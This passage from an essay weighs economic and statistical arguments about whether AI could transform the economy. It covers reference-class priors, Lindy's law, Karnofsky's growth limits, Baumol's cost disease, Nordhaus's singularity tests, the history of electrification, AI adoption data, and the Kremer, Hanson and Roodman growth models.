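| 300,000 years of human existence | 100-year life | 0.033% |
| 12,000 years since farming began | 100-year life | 0.8% |
| Everyone ever born | people alive now | 7% |
| Logarithmic growth in output from $4 billion | about 43 years | 11% |
| Logarithmic growth in TFP, as Alexander reads it | about 43 years | 15% |
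| Logarithmic growth in output from $0.5 trillion | about 43 years | 20% |
| Absolute growth in output | about 43 years | 67% |

These answers differ by a factor of 2,000 because each row takes its starting probability from a different set of cases, called a reference class. The facts behind the answers are hardly in dispute.

We can roughly test the first row against the past. Both of the great economic revolutions, farming and industry, happened in the last 12,000 of humanity's 250,000 years. If such revolutions were equally likely in any year, the chance of both falling so late would be about 1 in 430. This is strong evidence against using calendar time to predict them, but it doesn't show which of the other rows to use instead.

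### From one invention to a revolution

The 15 percent is Alexander's estimate of the chance that the most important single advance so far happened in deBoer's lifetime. To estimate the chance of a transformation, he follows Hanson and counts changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. There have been two, so he doubles 15 percent to about 30 percent. He notes that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago, which is roughly consistent with a 30 percent chance per lifetime.

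The arithmetic of the doubling is nearly right. If each of two events has a 15 percent chance of happening in a given period, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85², or 28 percent. A bigger problem is that the count of revolutions and the record of progress have to cover the same history. Economists can't calculate TFP for the Stone Age, so a TFP chart leaves out the growth that farming brought, as does a count of output that starts at $0.5 trillion. Each of those records covers only one revolution, so the estimate should stay at 15 or 20 percent. A record that starts before farming covers both, but each then has an 11 percent chance, so the chance of at least one is about 20 percent.

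The consistent versions give a chance of 15 to 20 percent, compared with Alexander's 30. But they cover only the four decades that deBoer had lived by 2024. Someone born now who lives for 80 years, with the same rate of growth, would see nearly twice as much progress, which raises the chance to around 30 percent. Ignoring the difference between a whole life and a life so far therefore happens to cancel Alexander's other error. He says in a footnote that he ignores it because it changes the results by no more than a factor of two or three.

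Two revolutions are also very few to estimate a rate from. If revolutions arrive at random, at a constant average rate per unit of logarithmic growth, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average number in a stretch of history like ours runs from 0.24 to 7.2. For a period with 11 percent of the growth, the chance of at least one revolution would then be between 3 and 54 percent.

Economic growth may not bring revolutions closer. World output was about $1 trillion in the early nineteenth century, so nearly half of all the logarithmic growth since before farming came after industrialisation began, and largely because of it. Alexander's method treats each of those later doublings of output as another chance for the next revolution to occur. That is reasonable if revolutions result from the general accumulation of inventions. But if the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual combination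 of cheap coal, high wages and open science, then the two centuries of growth that followed may have done little to make another revolution more likely.

### The view from 1860 and 1910

In his reply, deBoer objects that Alexander's reasoning would have worked equally well for people in the 1810s, the 1860s or the 1910s, yet Alexander seems to believe that the present matters more. Growth figures support deBoer's objection. World output grew by a factor of about 2.5 between 1870 and 1913, a period as long as deBoer's life up to 2024. Counting from $4 billion again, that was about 13 percent of all logarithmic growth up to 1913, slightly more than the 11 percent for deBoer's own lifetime.

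These dates are awkward for his case. The 1810s fell within the Industrial Revolution. DeBoer, following Gordon, thinks life changed most between 1870 and 1970. A young adult in the 1860s was about to live through much of that period, and the 1910s were in the middle of it. Following his rule, all three people would have expected ordinary times, and by his own account of history all three would have been wrong. Someone who turned 20 in 1970 would have been a better example, since that person has seen fast computers but no new growth era. If the chance of a new growth era is 30 percent per lifetime, about seven lifetimes in ten should pass without one.

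deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, a later essay, uses a different reference class: people who have announced a great break in history. His examples include the Jacobins, who expected a republic of virtue and reason, and a Xhosa girl whose prophecy led her people to slaughter their cattle and starve. He adds the scientists who thought that the Human Genome Project would soon transform medicine. Nearly all such announcements have failed, and those who make one today have to explain why they are different. This is a good reason to distrust the announcements, but it says little about how often revolutions occur, because the farmers and mill owners who brought about the two real ones were not acting on a prophecy.

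He also writes that "tomorrow will be more or less like today" is easily the best bet anyone can make. That is true of tomorrow, but a 30 percent chance over 80 years works out to about 1 in 80,000 on any given day. A person could therefore win that bet every day for decades and learn almost nothing about whether the 30 percent was right.

Part of the disagreement arises because deBoer mostly attacks a different claim, that ours is the most important period in history. Only one period can be the most important, so if human history contains 3,000 centuries, their chances must average 1 in 3,000, however many revolutions there are. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill discussed a similar claim, which he called the hinge of history hypothesis, that we are living at the most influential time ever. According to the Global Priorities Institute's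 *Summary* of a later paper, MacAskill measures influence by how much good a person can do by spending money directly, and he argues against the hypothesis partly because its base rate is low.

A transformation does not have to be the most important event of all time. The Industrial Revolution was a transformation even if something larger happens in the year 5000. Low odds of the hinge of history therefore do not imply low odds of a transformation, and claiming that a transformation would also be the hinge does not strengthen the argument for expecting one.

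Alexander and deBoer both accept that evidence can override a prior. Alexander gives the example of being born in Los Angeles, which has a prior probability of about 0.05 percent. A baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. One of deBoer's readers, referring to nuclear weapons, makes the same point with a passenger who calculates the risk of a plane crash from ten million safe departures just after a wing has come off. The two writers disagree about whether anything so conspicuous has happened yet with AI. deBoer says he will be impressed when people can show him changes as obvious as those in a town that had just got electric light. That is a sensible test of whether a transformation has taken place, but it can't be used to predict one.

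### Lindy's law

Lindy's law also gives a starting probability, based on the age of a trend. In his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains it with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should not expect the first to erupt in the next hour, because that would mean they had arrived in the last tiny fraction of a very long cycle. The second will probably erupt within the hour.

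He applies this to AI by dating the current era of rapid progress to 2019, seven years before he wrote. A person who knew nothing about the causes would then give the trend a 22 percent chance of ending within two years. To derive this, suppose that an observer arrives at a random moment in the life of a trend, so that the share of its total duration already past is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend of age *t* will end within another *s* years only if that share is more than *t*/(*t* + *s*). The probability of this is

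1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

With *t* = 7 and *s* = 2, the result is 2/9, or 22 percent. The chance of ending within seven years is one half.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published the same rule as a temporal Copernican principle. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993) calculated with 95 percent confidence that the human species would last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total. His favourite example was the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969. He gave it a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell twenty years later.

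Lindy's law has more than one version, and they give different answers. In general, suppose that the chance of a trend of age *t* lasting another *s* years is

(t/(t + s))^α

This is a Pareto distribution, and a higher exponent α means that long lives are rarer. Alexander's 22 percent assumes that α is 1. The median remaining life then equals the current age, as he says at one point. He also says that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it already has, but with α equal to 1, the average remaining life is infinite because a few extremely long-lived trends dominate the average.

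For the average to equal the age, α has to be 2. The derivation in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns signals from other civilisations, shows why. Let S(t) be the share of trends that last at least *t* years. The average remaining life at age *t* is the area under S beyond *t*, divided by S(t). If this equals *a* times the age, the area is *a*·*t*·S(t), and differentiating both sides gives

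−S = aS + atS′, so S′/S = −(1 + 1/a)/t

S is therefore proportional to *t* raised to the power −(1 + 1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the average remaining life equals the age, and S is proportional to 1/*t*². The chance that the seven-year trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or about 40 percent, nearly twice Alexander's figure.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, estimated an exponent from real data, the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Beyond a peak at 50 to 100 days, and leaving out a few very long runs, the distribution implies an α of about 0.7. For a seven-year-old trend, the three exponents give:

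| Exponent | Ends within two years | Lasts at least seven more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (Broadway shows) | 16% | 62% |
| 1 (median remaining life equals age) | 22% | 50% |
| 2 (average remaining life equals age) | 40% | 25% |

Gott's method is unreliable for Broadway shows that have just opened. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5 percent chance of closing within 156 days, but Olum found that the true figure was 78 percent. A new show has a typical run ahead of it, and its age is almost no help in predicting how long that run will be.

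Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives more extreme examples. A guest at a woman's 50th birthday party who applied the rule would give her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. A prisoner who knows that a 30-minute timer has been running for 20 minutes would calculate, by the rule, a two-thirds chance that at least ten minutes remain, when exactly ten remain. Caves shows that the principle behind the rule, that an observer's moment is not special, stops being useful once the observer learns the thing's age. The prediction then depends on what the observer already believed about how long such things last, and the rule is right only for someone who knows of no typical time scale.

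Consistent with this, Alexander reserves the law for "conditions of true ignorance". But hardly anyone is that ignorant about AI. For example, the limits on developers' spending already set a time scale for the growth of training computation. Someone who knows about these limits should take them into account and use the law only for whatever remains unexplained.

The estimate depends on the start date, as it did with world output. If the trend began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, it is 14 years old and has a 12.5 percent chance of ending within two years. If it began with the faster growth that METR measured from 2024, the chance is 50 percent. The law applies to any change in the shape of a trend, so the trend could end by speeding up as well as by levelling off.

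The same rule can be used to estimate how long ordinary economic growth will last. The world economy has grown by a percent or more a year for about two centuries, so the rule gives an 80/280, or 29 percent, chance that this pattern changes within an 80-year life. That is close to Alexander's 30 percent estimate for a transformation, but it includes every way growth could change, including a long decline.

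### Growth that cannot last

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that the present pattern of growth must eventually end. He assumes growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest economies, which doubles output every 35 years. After 8,200 years, output would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present level. By his high estimate, our galaxy contains about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

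He also cites a similar calculation for energy, in which energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would reach the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. At 3 percent growth, the economy reaches the same multiple after about 5,500 years, and at 1 percent after about 16,000. The precise assumptions matter little, because all of these periods are short compared with the 250,000 years that humans have existed.

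Some readers objected that value is not limited by matter, since creative people can keep making life better with the same materials. Karnofsky responds in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. His original essay had already granted that a civilisation might find a way to support several of today's economies per atom, but only by changing how people live more radically than ever before. Growth at the present rate for 8,200 years would therefore bring a transformation, though perhaps a very gradual one.

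If growth must end within about 82 centuries, ours is one of at most 80 or so that can grow this fast, unless there are also long periods of decline. Even if humanity lasts only the 3,000 centuries deBoer assumed, that is under 3 percent of them. Our century is also one of the two fastest so far. This shows that our era is not ordinary, and it is a better way to judge that than deBoer's argument because it rests on a measured growth rate and a physical limit.

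But an unusual era can contain many similar centuries. Other readers told Karnofsky to call them in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he responds by imagining an observer billions of years old, to whom the present rate of growth has only just begun. This helps show how strange the last two centuries are, but it is much less useful to someone making plans for 2060. If the end of present growth were equally likely in each of the next 82 centuries, the chance that it comes in this one would be 1.2 percent. The chance could well be higher, but the limit is not a reason to think so.

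Karnofsky describes three ways present growth could end, and the limit does not determine which will happen. In stagnation, people run out of new ideas and resources, and growth fades to almost nothing. In collapse, a catastrophe destroys so much that the economy never regains today's rate of growth. In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year or even every month, so it reaches the limit sooner. Doubling every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and doubling every month for at most about 20.

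All three are equally consistent with the arithmetic. So is a slow decline in which growth falls to 1 percent by 2100 and to zero over the following thousand years, with no generation noticing much change from its parents' time. Karnofsky does not think stagnation is the most likely outcome. His reason is that growth has sped up over the long run of history, and a reader can accept everything he says about atoms while doubting that growth will speed up again.

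## Why faster computing may not speed up everything else

People who expect economic growth to speed up again often name computing as the cause. For computing to have this effect, more of it has to produce better results, inputs that improve more slowly must not limit those results, and companies have to change how they work. Any of these conditions can fail while chips keep improving.

### From computing power to useful results

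*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects data on computing use and the quality of results in five fields. The measure for chess and Go is the program's Elo rating, a scale on which a player 242 points ahead should score about 80 percent against the opponent. For weather, it is the error in American temperature forecasts; for protein folding, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted shape matches the real one; and for oil, the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeeded.

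| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Yearly growth in computing used | Time for tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 7 years |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 3.4 years |
| Temperature, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 51% | 5.6 years |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 145% | 2.6 years |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points | 70% | 4.3 years |

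In each field, performance improved roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. If the same relationship held, cutting the error by one more degree would take about a thousand times as much computing power, or 17 years of growth at the past pace.

Faster computing may not speed up everything else, partly because some tasks need far more computing for each modest improvement. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their length, width and height takes eight times as much computing. Similarly, if each chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, a program must check 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead.

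Some fields also get harder over time. BP's success rate for a given amount of computing fell by about 14 percentage points a year, because companies had already drilled the easier sites. At the pace in the table, extra computing added only about 10 points a year.

However, the contrast between exponential input and steady output depends on the unit of measurement. Elo is a logarithmic scale, and a gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four, so chess programs also improved exponentially when measured in odds. Degrees of forecast error and numbers of successful wells are more natural units, so the contrast is more meaningful in those cases.

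The data are also thin in places. Thompson and colleagues found usable computing figures for only five protein-folding systems, and they could use the records of only one of four oil companies, BP. They attribute between 49 and 94 percent of the variation in performance to computing power, but anything else that improved steadily over the same years, such as software, would show a similar correlation. Software did improve in chess, where they cite an estimate that a modern program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. They reply that engineers have run experiments in which more computing improves results, but those experiments don't measure how much of the past improvement came from computing.

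Better methods can also change the relationship between computing power and results. The weather data end in 2017, so they don't include GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. In 2023 it beat the leading conventional system on most measures, with far less computing per forecast.

Even large technical gains may be worth little relative to the whole economy. The computing power used for weather forecasts has grown nearly a trillion-fold since 1956. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that these forecasts are worth about $41 billion a year to Americans (in 2021 dollars), less than 0.2 percent of national output.

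### Bottlenecks and Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why the performing arts kept getting more expensive. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to play now as it did in Beethoven's day. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they used to, and their pay has risen accordingly. Orchestras have to raise pay too, or they would lose their musicians, so concerts cost more even though the performances haven't changed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it affects nursing, teaching and other work in which productivity rises slowly.

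When productivity rises in only some kinds of work, growth of the whole economy can slow. Suppose 100 workers either make gadgets or care for the sick, each worker produces one unit, and people always want equal amounts of both. Fifty workers then do each job. If gadget makers become ten times as productive, about nine can make the gadgets while 91 people provide care, and output of each rises from 50 to 91 units, or 82 percent. Another tenfold improvement raises output to 99 units, a gain of 9 percent. A third adds less than 1 percent, because nearly everyone already works in care.

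When computing is a small share of a business's costs, making it cheaper may raise output only slightly. Suppose a company spends $10 of every $100 on computing and $90 on staff, buildings and materials, and needs them all in fixed proportions. If computing becomes free, the company can make for $90 what used to cost $100, so its old budget buys 100/90 times as much output, an increase of only 11 percent. Halving the price of computing would already have raised output by 5 percent, and once the price has fallen to a hundredth of its original level, making computing free adds only about a tenth of a percentage point.

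If an input that makes up a share *s* of costs becomes free, output from the same budget rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. The remaining inputs limit any further increase.

### How easily computing replaces other inputs

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. A shop can replace some cashiers with self-service tills, and an airline can use better software instead of spare aircraft. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If it is zero, the proportions are fixed. If it is one, a company responds to a cheaper input by using just enough more of it to keep that input's share of costs the same. If it is above one, that share rises.

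For a company that starts with 10 percent of its costs in computing, a standard formula gives the cost of one unit of output as

cost = (0.1 × p^(1−σ) + 0.9)^(1/(1−σ))

where *p* is the price of computing relative to its starting level and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1, the formula becomes p^0.1. If other prices stay the same, output from the original budget changes as follows:

| Elasticity | Output when computing costs a hundredth as much | Computing's share of costs at that point | Output when computing costs a millionth as much |
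|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 times | 0.1% | 1.11 times |
| 0.5 | 1.21 times | 1% | 1.23 times |
| 1 | 1.58 times | 10% | 4.0 times |
| 1.25 | 2.2 times | 26% | 270 times |
| 2 | 11 times | 92% | 100,000 times |

The fourth claim depends heavily on this elasticity. If it is 0.5, a millionfold fall in the price of computing raises output little more than a hundredfold fall would. If it is 2, computing comes to account for most spending, and further progress in chips raises output almost one for one.

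William Nordhaus (2015), who compiled the long record of computing costs, applied this reasoning to the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He first looked at what people buy. If shoppers respond to cheaper electronics by spending a larger share of their income on them, the fast-improving sector becomes a larger part of the economy and total growth speeds up. He called this Baumol's cost euphoria.

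He compared prices and spending across up to 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Over the full period, people tended to spend a smaller share on things that got relatively cheaper, so the predicted acceleration in growth did not occur. In recent decades they tended to spend a larger share on such things, but the effect was not statistically significant. The results for information technology were mixed. The share of spending on information equipment rose while its relative price fell by about 21 percent a year, but the share spent on video equipment fell even though it was also getting cheaper rapidly.

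The effect on growth was small in either case. Nordhaus estimated that shifts in spending had slowed consumption growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of petrol. Baumol's disease is therefore a poor explanation for the weak productivity growth of recent decades, but a better reason to doubt that progress in one industry will speed up all the others.

Even if the elasticity of substitution between computers and other goods is above one, computers can take a very long time to become a large share of consumption. They made up about 2 percent of consumption in 2000, and their relative price was falling by about 10 percent a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of computer spending to other spending grows by 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, computers would take about 156 years to reach half of all consumption.

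### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Growth can speed up more dramatically if computers replace labour in production. Nordhaus's model divides inputs into labour and information capital, meaning machines and software that process information. Output then grows at the rate

α × (growth in capital + growth in its efficiency) + (1 − α) × growth in labour

where α is capital's share of income. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, α shrinks towards zero as capital improves. Output growth then falls towards the growth of the workforce, however fast computers get better. If the elasticity is above one, α rises towards one. Production comes to depend almost entirely on capital, and capital can be used to make more capital. Since each machine is also more efficient than the last, growth keeps accelerating.

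In one simulation, Nordhaus assumed a constant workforce, capital whose efficiency improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth stayed fairly ordinary for decades, then exploded after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. All of the acceleration comes from capital's growing share.

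Nordhaus defined a singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. In the simulation this happens when capital's share of income passes about 80 percent. The published article, Nordhaus (2021), uses six tests of whether the United States is heading that way. In working versions with data up to between 2012 and 2015, the results were:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Projected date |
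|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: too close to one to tell | None |
| Rising productivity growth | Failed | None |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Passed: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Failed: the ratio had drifted down since 1960 | None |
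| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Passed, but the rise was slow | More than a century away |
| Rising productivity growth outside information technology | Failed | None |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. The failed tests are good evidence that computing had not begun to take over the economy by the mid-2010s. The projected dates are much weaker evidence, because he got the date of 2100 by extending a trend measured over little more than a decade for another 85 years, and the margin of 20 years reflects only his choice of starting dates. He also noted that housing and measurement problems may explain much of the rise in capital's share. If AI makes it much easier to replace workers, trends from before 2015 will not show when the change will come.

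More recent data have not changed the overall result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows indicators based on Nordhaus's six and in July 2026 found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Productivity growth has recovered somewhat. Fortune reported Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American labour productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, although the official figure is 2.2 percent.

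Investment has changed more. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the five largest cloud-computing companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and one economic study projects $1.09 trillion in 2027, or about 19 percent of American private fixed investment. The study's model implies that average growth would have to rise from 2 to 7 percent a year to justify such spending. The spending is evidence of what the companies expect, but they may be wrong. Heavy spending on data centres could also raise Nordhaus's measures of capital before AI has replaced many workers.

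### Electric motors in factories

Supporters of the fourth claim often reply that large gains take time, and their best example is the history of electricity. The economic historian Paul David, alluding to Solow's remark about computers, wrote that people in 1900 could have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics" (David 1989).

Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from one large engine, through shafts and belts. As History News Network explains, this meant stacking the work on several floors and arranging machines by how much power they needed rather than by the order of production. The first factories to electrify often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept everything else, and their productivity barely improved.

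Owners later used several motors, each driving a group of machines, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines so that materials moved straight through. Workers could change one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that the extra output these changes produced from the same labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

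American factories were slow to switch to electric power. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that replacing a serviceable plant was usually unprofitable, and that electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electric motors provided just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. After about three decades of growing by less than 1 percent a year, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

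Electricity was only one cause of this. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. David and Wright argue that expensive labour gave employers a reason to reorganise work just as electric motors made it easier to do so.

This history shows that a large gain can follow a long delay. It is not evidence that a gain is coming, because a technology that will never raise productivity much looks the same during the delay. When the gain came in the 1920s, TFP across the whole American private economy still grew by only about 2 percent a year. That was an excellent decade, but a similar one for AI would fall far short of a transformation as large as the industrial revolution.

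Electrification would also have failed one of Nordhaus's tests, which requires capital per unit of output to rise, because that ratio fell in manufacturing in the 1920s. His tests are meant to detect machines replacing labour throughout the economy, so they could miss an ordinary productivity boom.

### How quickly companies adopt AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, over decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Although a laboratory can improve a model in months, a hospital has to test it, train staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy regulators before using it.

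"AI as Normal Technology" describes a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but an independent study found that it missed two thirds of cases. The paper also argues that counting users exaggerates adoption. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

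That usage figure is now old, and companies can use AI through computers they already own, without the rebuilding that electric motors required. A new company can also organise itself around AI from the start, and competition from such companies may force older ones to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires a human decision, and weaker for work such as drafting advertisements.

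Census Bureau survey data from 2026 show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 percent to 22 percent in eight months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed these figures in August. The share will pass half in a little under five years if it keeps rising by four points every eight months, or in a little over three if it follows an S-curve. Either would be much faster than the electrification of factories, but a firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

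Software companies are a better place to look for early effects because their staff adopted AI quickly and need no new buildings to use it. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A bottleneck could produce these numbers. If writing code is 36 percent of the work behind a release, and programmers do it 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before, releases rise by 30 percent. The rest includes deciding what to build, checking the code and fixing faults. This is only an illustration, because the 180 percent increase in coding activity is the top of a range, and more activity may not mean more useful code. Downloads are also limited by how many new programs people want. Some of the benefit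 may also be better software rather than more software, which neither count would measure.

### If AI can replace labour in general

The strongest reply to these arguments is that AI may eventually do almost any work people do, so labour would no longer be the bottleneck. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of this possibility and finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and reduce labour's share of income, even without automating research.

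The same formula that implies only a small gain in output from free computing implies a very large one if AI automates nearly all work. Suppose AI does a share *s* of all work at negligible cost, people move to the remaining work, and every task is still necessary. Output then rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Automating 10 percent of work raises output by 11 percent, automating half doubles it, automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred.

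The effect on growth also depends on how quickly automation happens. Automating 90 percent of work over 30 years would add about 8 percent a year to growth, enough by itself to double output roughly every nine years, compared with about fifteen years for the world economy in the industrial era. Automating 99 percent over the same period would double output every four and a half years. These figures assume that energy, land and materials do not become bottlenecks in turn, and that people do not insist on human carers, judges or teachers.

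Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel have argued that labour's share of income will go to zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, responds that such scenarios combine several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Rapid progress in chips does not settle either question. Progress on METR's time horizon is more relevant, but it provides little evidence of whether machines can lift patients or repair roofs.

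Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) proposes a falling labour share as the surest sign that AI agents are replacing workers. This is a reasonable sign to watch, because when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, capital's share of income rises as capital gets cheaper. But labour's share can also fall for other reasons, as it did after 2000. Wages are a less reliable sign. In Nordhaus's simulation, they rise extremely fast even as labour's share shrinks towards zero, because the economy grows even faster.

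Several signs together would be more convincing. If AI is replacing labour in general, productivity should rise quickly in work that computers have so far affected little, such as nursing, teaching and building, and the prices of those services should fall relative to other goods. Labour's share of income should fall at the same time. In software, sales and use should start rising along with the amount of code. TFP growth well above the 1.9 percent average of 1920–1970, sustained for five years or more, would be hard to explain by a construction boom or a temporary fall in hiring. It would show that AI was affecting the economy in a way that fifty years of cheaper computing had not, though it would not prove that a transformation was under way.

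## Whether progress can speed up further progress

Computing could bring a break with the past, even though some activities elsewhere in the economy improve slowly, if progress in technology made later progress faster. This is the strongest reason to expect a transformation, because it rests on a cause rather than on extrapolation from past trends. Several economists think the same cause drove growth for most of human history, with people supplying the ideas, and the newer suggestion is that machines could supply them.

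### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. A plough works one field at a time, but inventing it takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers copy the design or a million do. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces new ideas twice as fast, and everyone can use them.

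Kremer added an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that people in earlier times turned better technology into more children rather than higher incomes. In his model, income per person is A × p^(α − 1), where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and α is labour's share of output. Land is fixed, so extra people lower income per person. For income per person to stay at subsistence level, population must rise in proportion to A^(1/(1 − α)). If α is two thirds, doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people, who then find ideas eight times as fast.

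In this model the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so growth is much faster than exponential. Kremer's historical figures fit this well until recently:

| Year | Population | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 1.82% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.02% |
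| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.81% |

Over the whole record, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. Kremer also compared societies that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Those with more land, and so probably more people at the start, developed technology faster. This supports his view that larger populations cause more invention, but the comparison covers only a handful of societies, which also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

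Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve in 1960. They calculated, apparently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, there were a little over 8 billion people.

### Separate eras or one accelerating curve

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate. He fitted two versions to estimates of world output since two million BC. One simply adds the eras together. The other, which he prefers, lets one era turn into the next more gradually or more abruptly. The doubling times are:

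| Era | Simple sum | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | no separate era |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next era, if the pattern repeats | about 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Industry would eventually settle at the 6.3-year pace. In the preferred version, the world in 2020 was only halfway through the change from farming to industry.

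Hanson assumed that the next era would bring another jump in growth like the previous ones. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 145 times faster with industry, and a jump of that size from a doubling time of 6.3 years would shorten it to a week or two. He wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a later version in which this became "could see".

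David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In his formula, the growth rate tends to rise with output, but random shocks such as plagues and wars can speed growth up or set it back. The fitted curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. The earlier *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* put the date at 2052, give or take ten years.

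Roodman illustrates the mechanism with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment raises each input to two. Doubling labour, capital and skills alone would double output, but technology has doubled as well, so output quadruples to four. Investment is now four times as large and raises each input from two to six, which takes output to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at one, output would only have doubled each generation.

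He does not expect infinite output, because real inventions take time to spread and the formula leaves out natural resources. When he added resources that a growing economy uses up, output in the model shot upwards and then collapsed. He takes the formula's infinite result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse.

His formula gives odds of 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes. But this calculation assumes the formula is right, which is what a sceptic doubts most. The fit also has systematic errors. Growth between 1820 and 1913 was faster than in almost all of his simulations, and growth since 1990 has been slower than in most of them.

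World growth has so far been slower than both forecasts implied. Hanson's preferred version implies that world output should have doubled in about 13 years from 2000, but by Roodman's figures it took 19. Roodman's fitted curve puts current growth at about 9 percent a year, but actual growth is about 3 percent. His updated paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), nevertheless gives the same median date of 2047. It also describes the more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up.

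### How much the ancient figures can show

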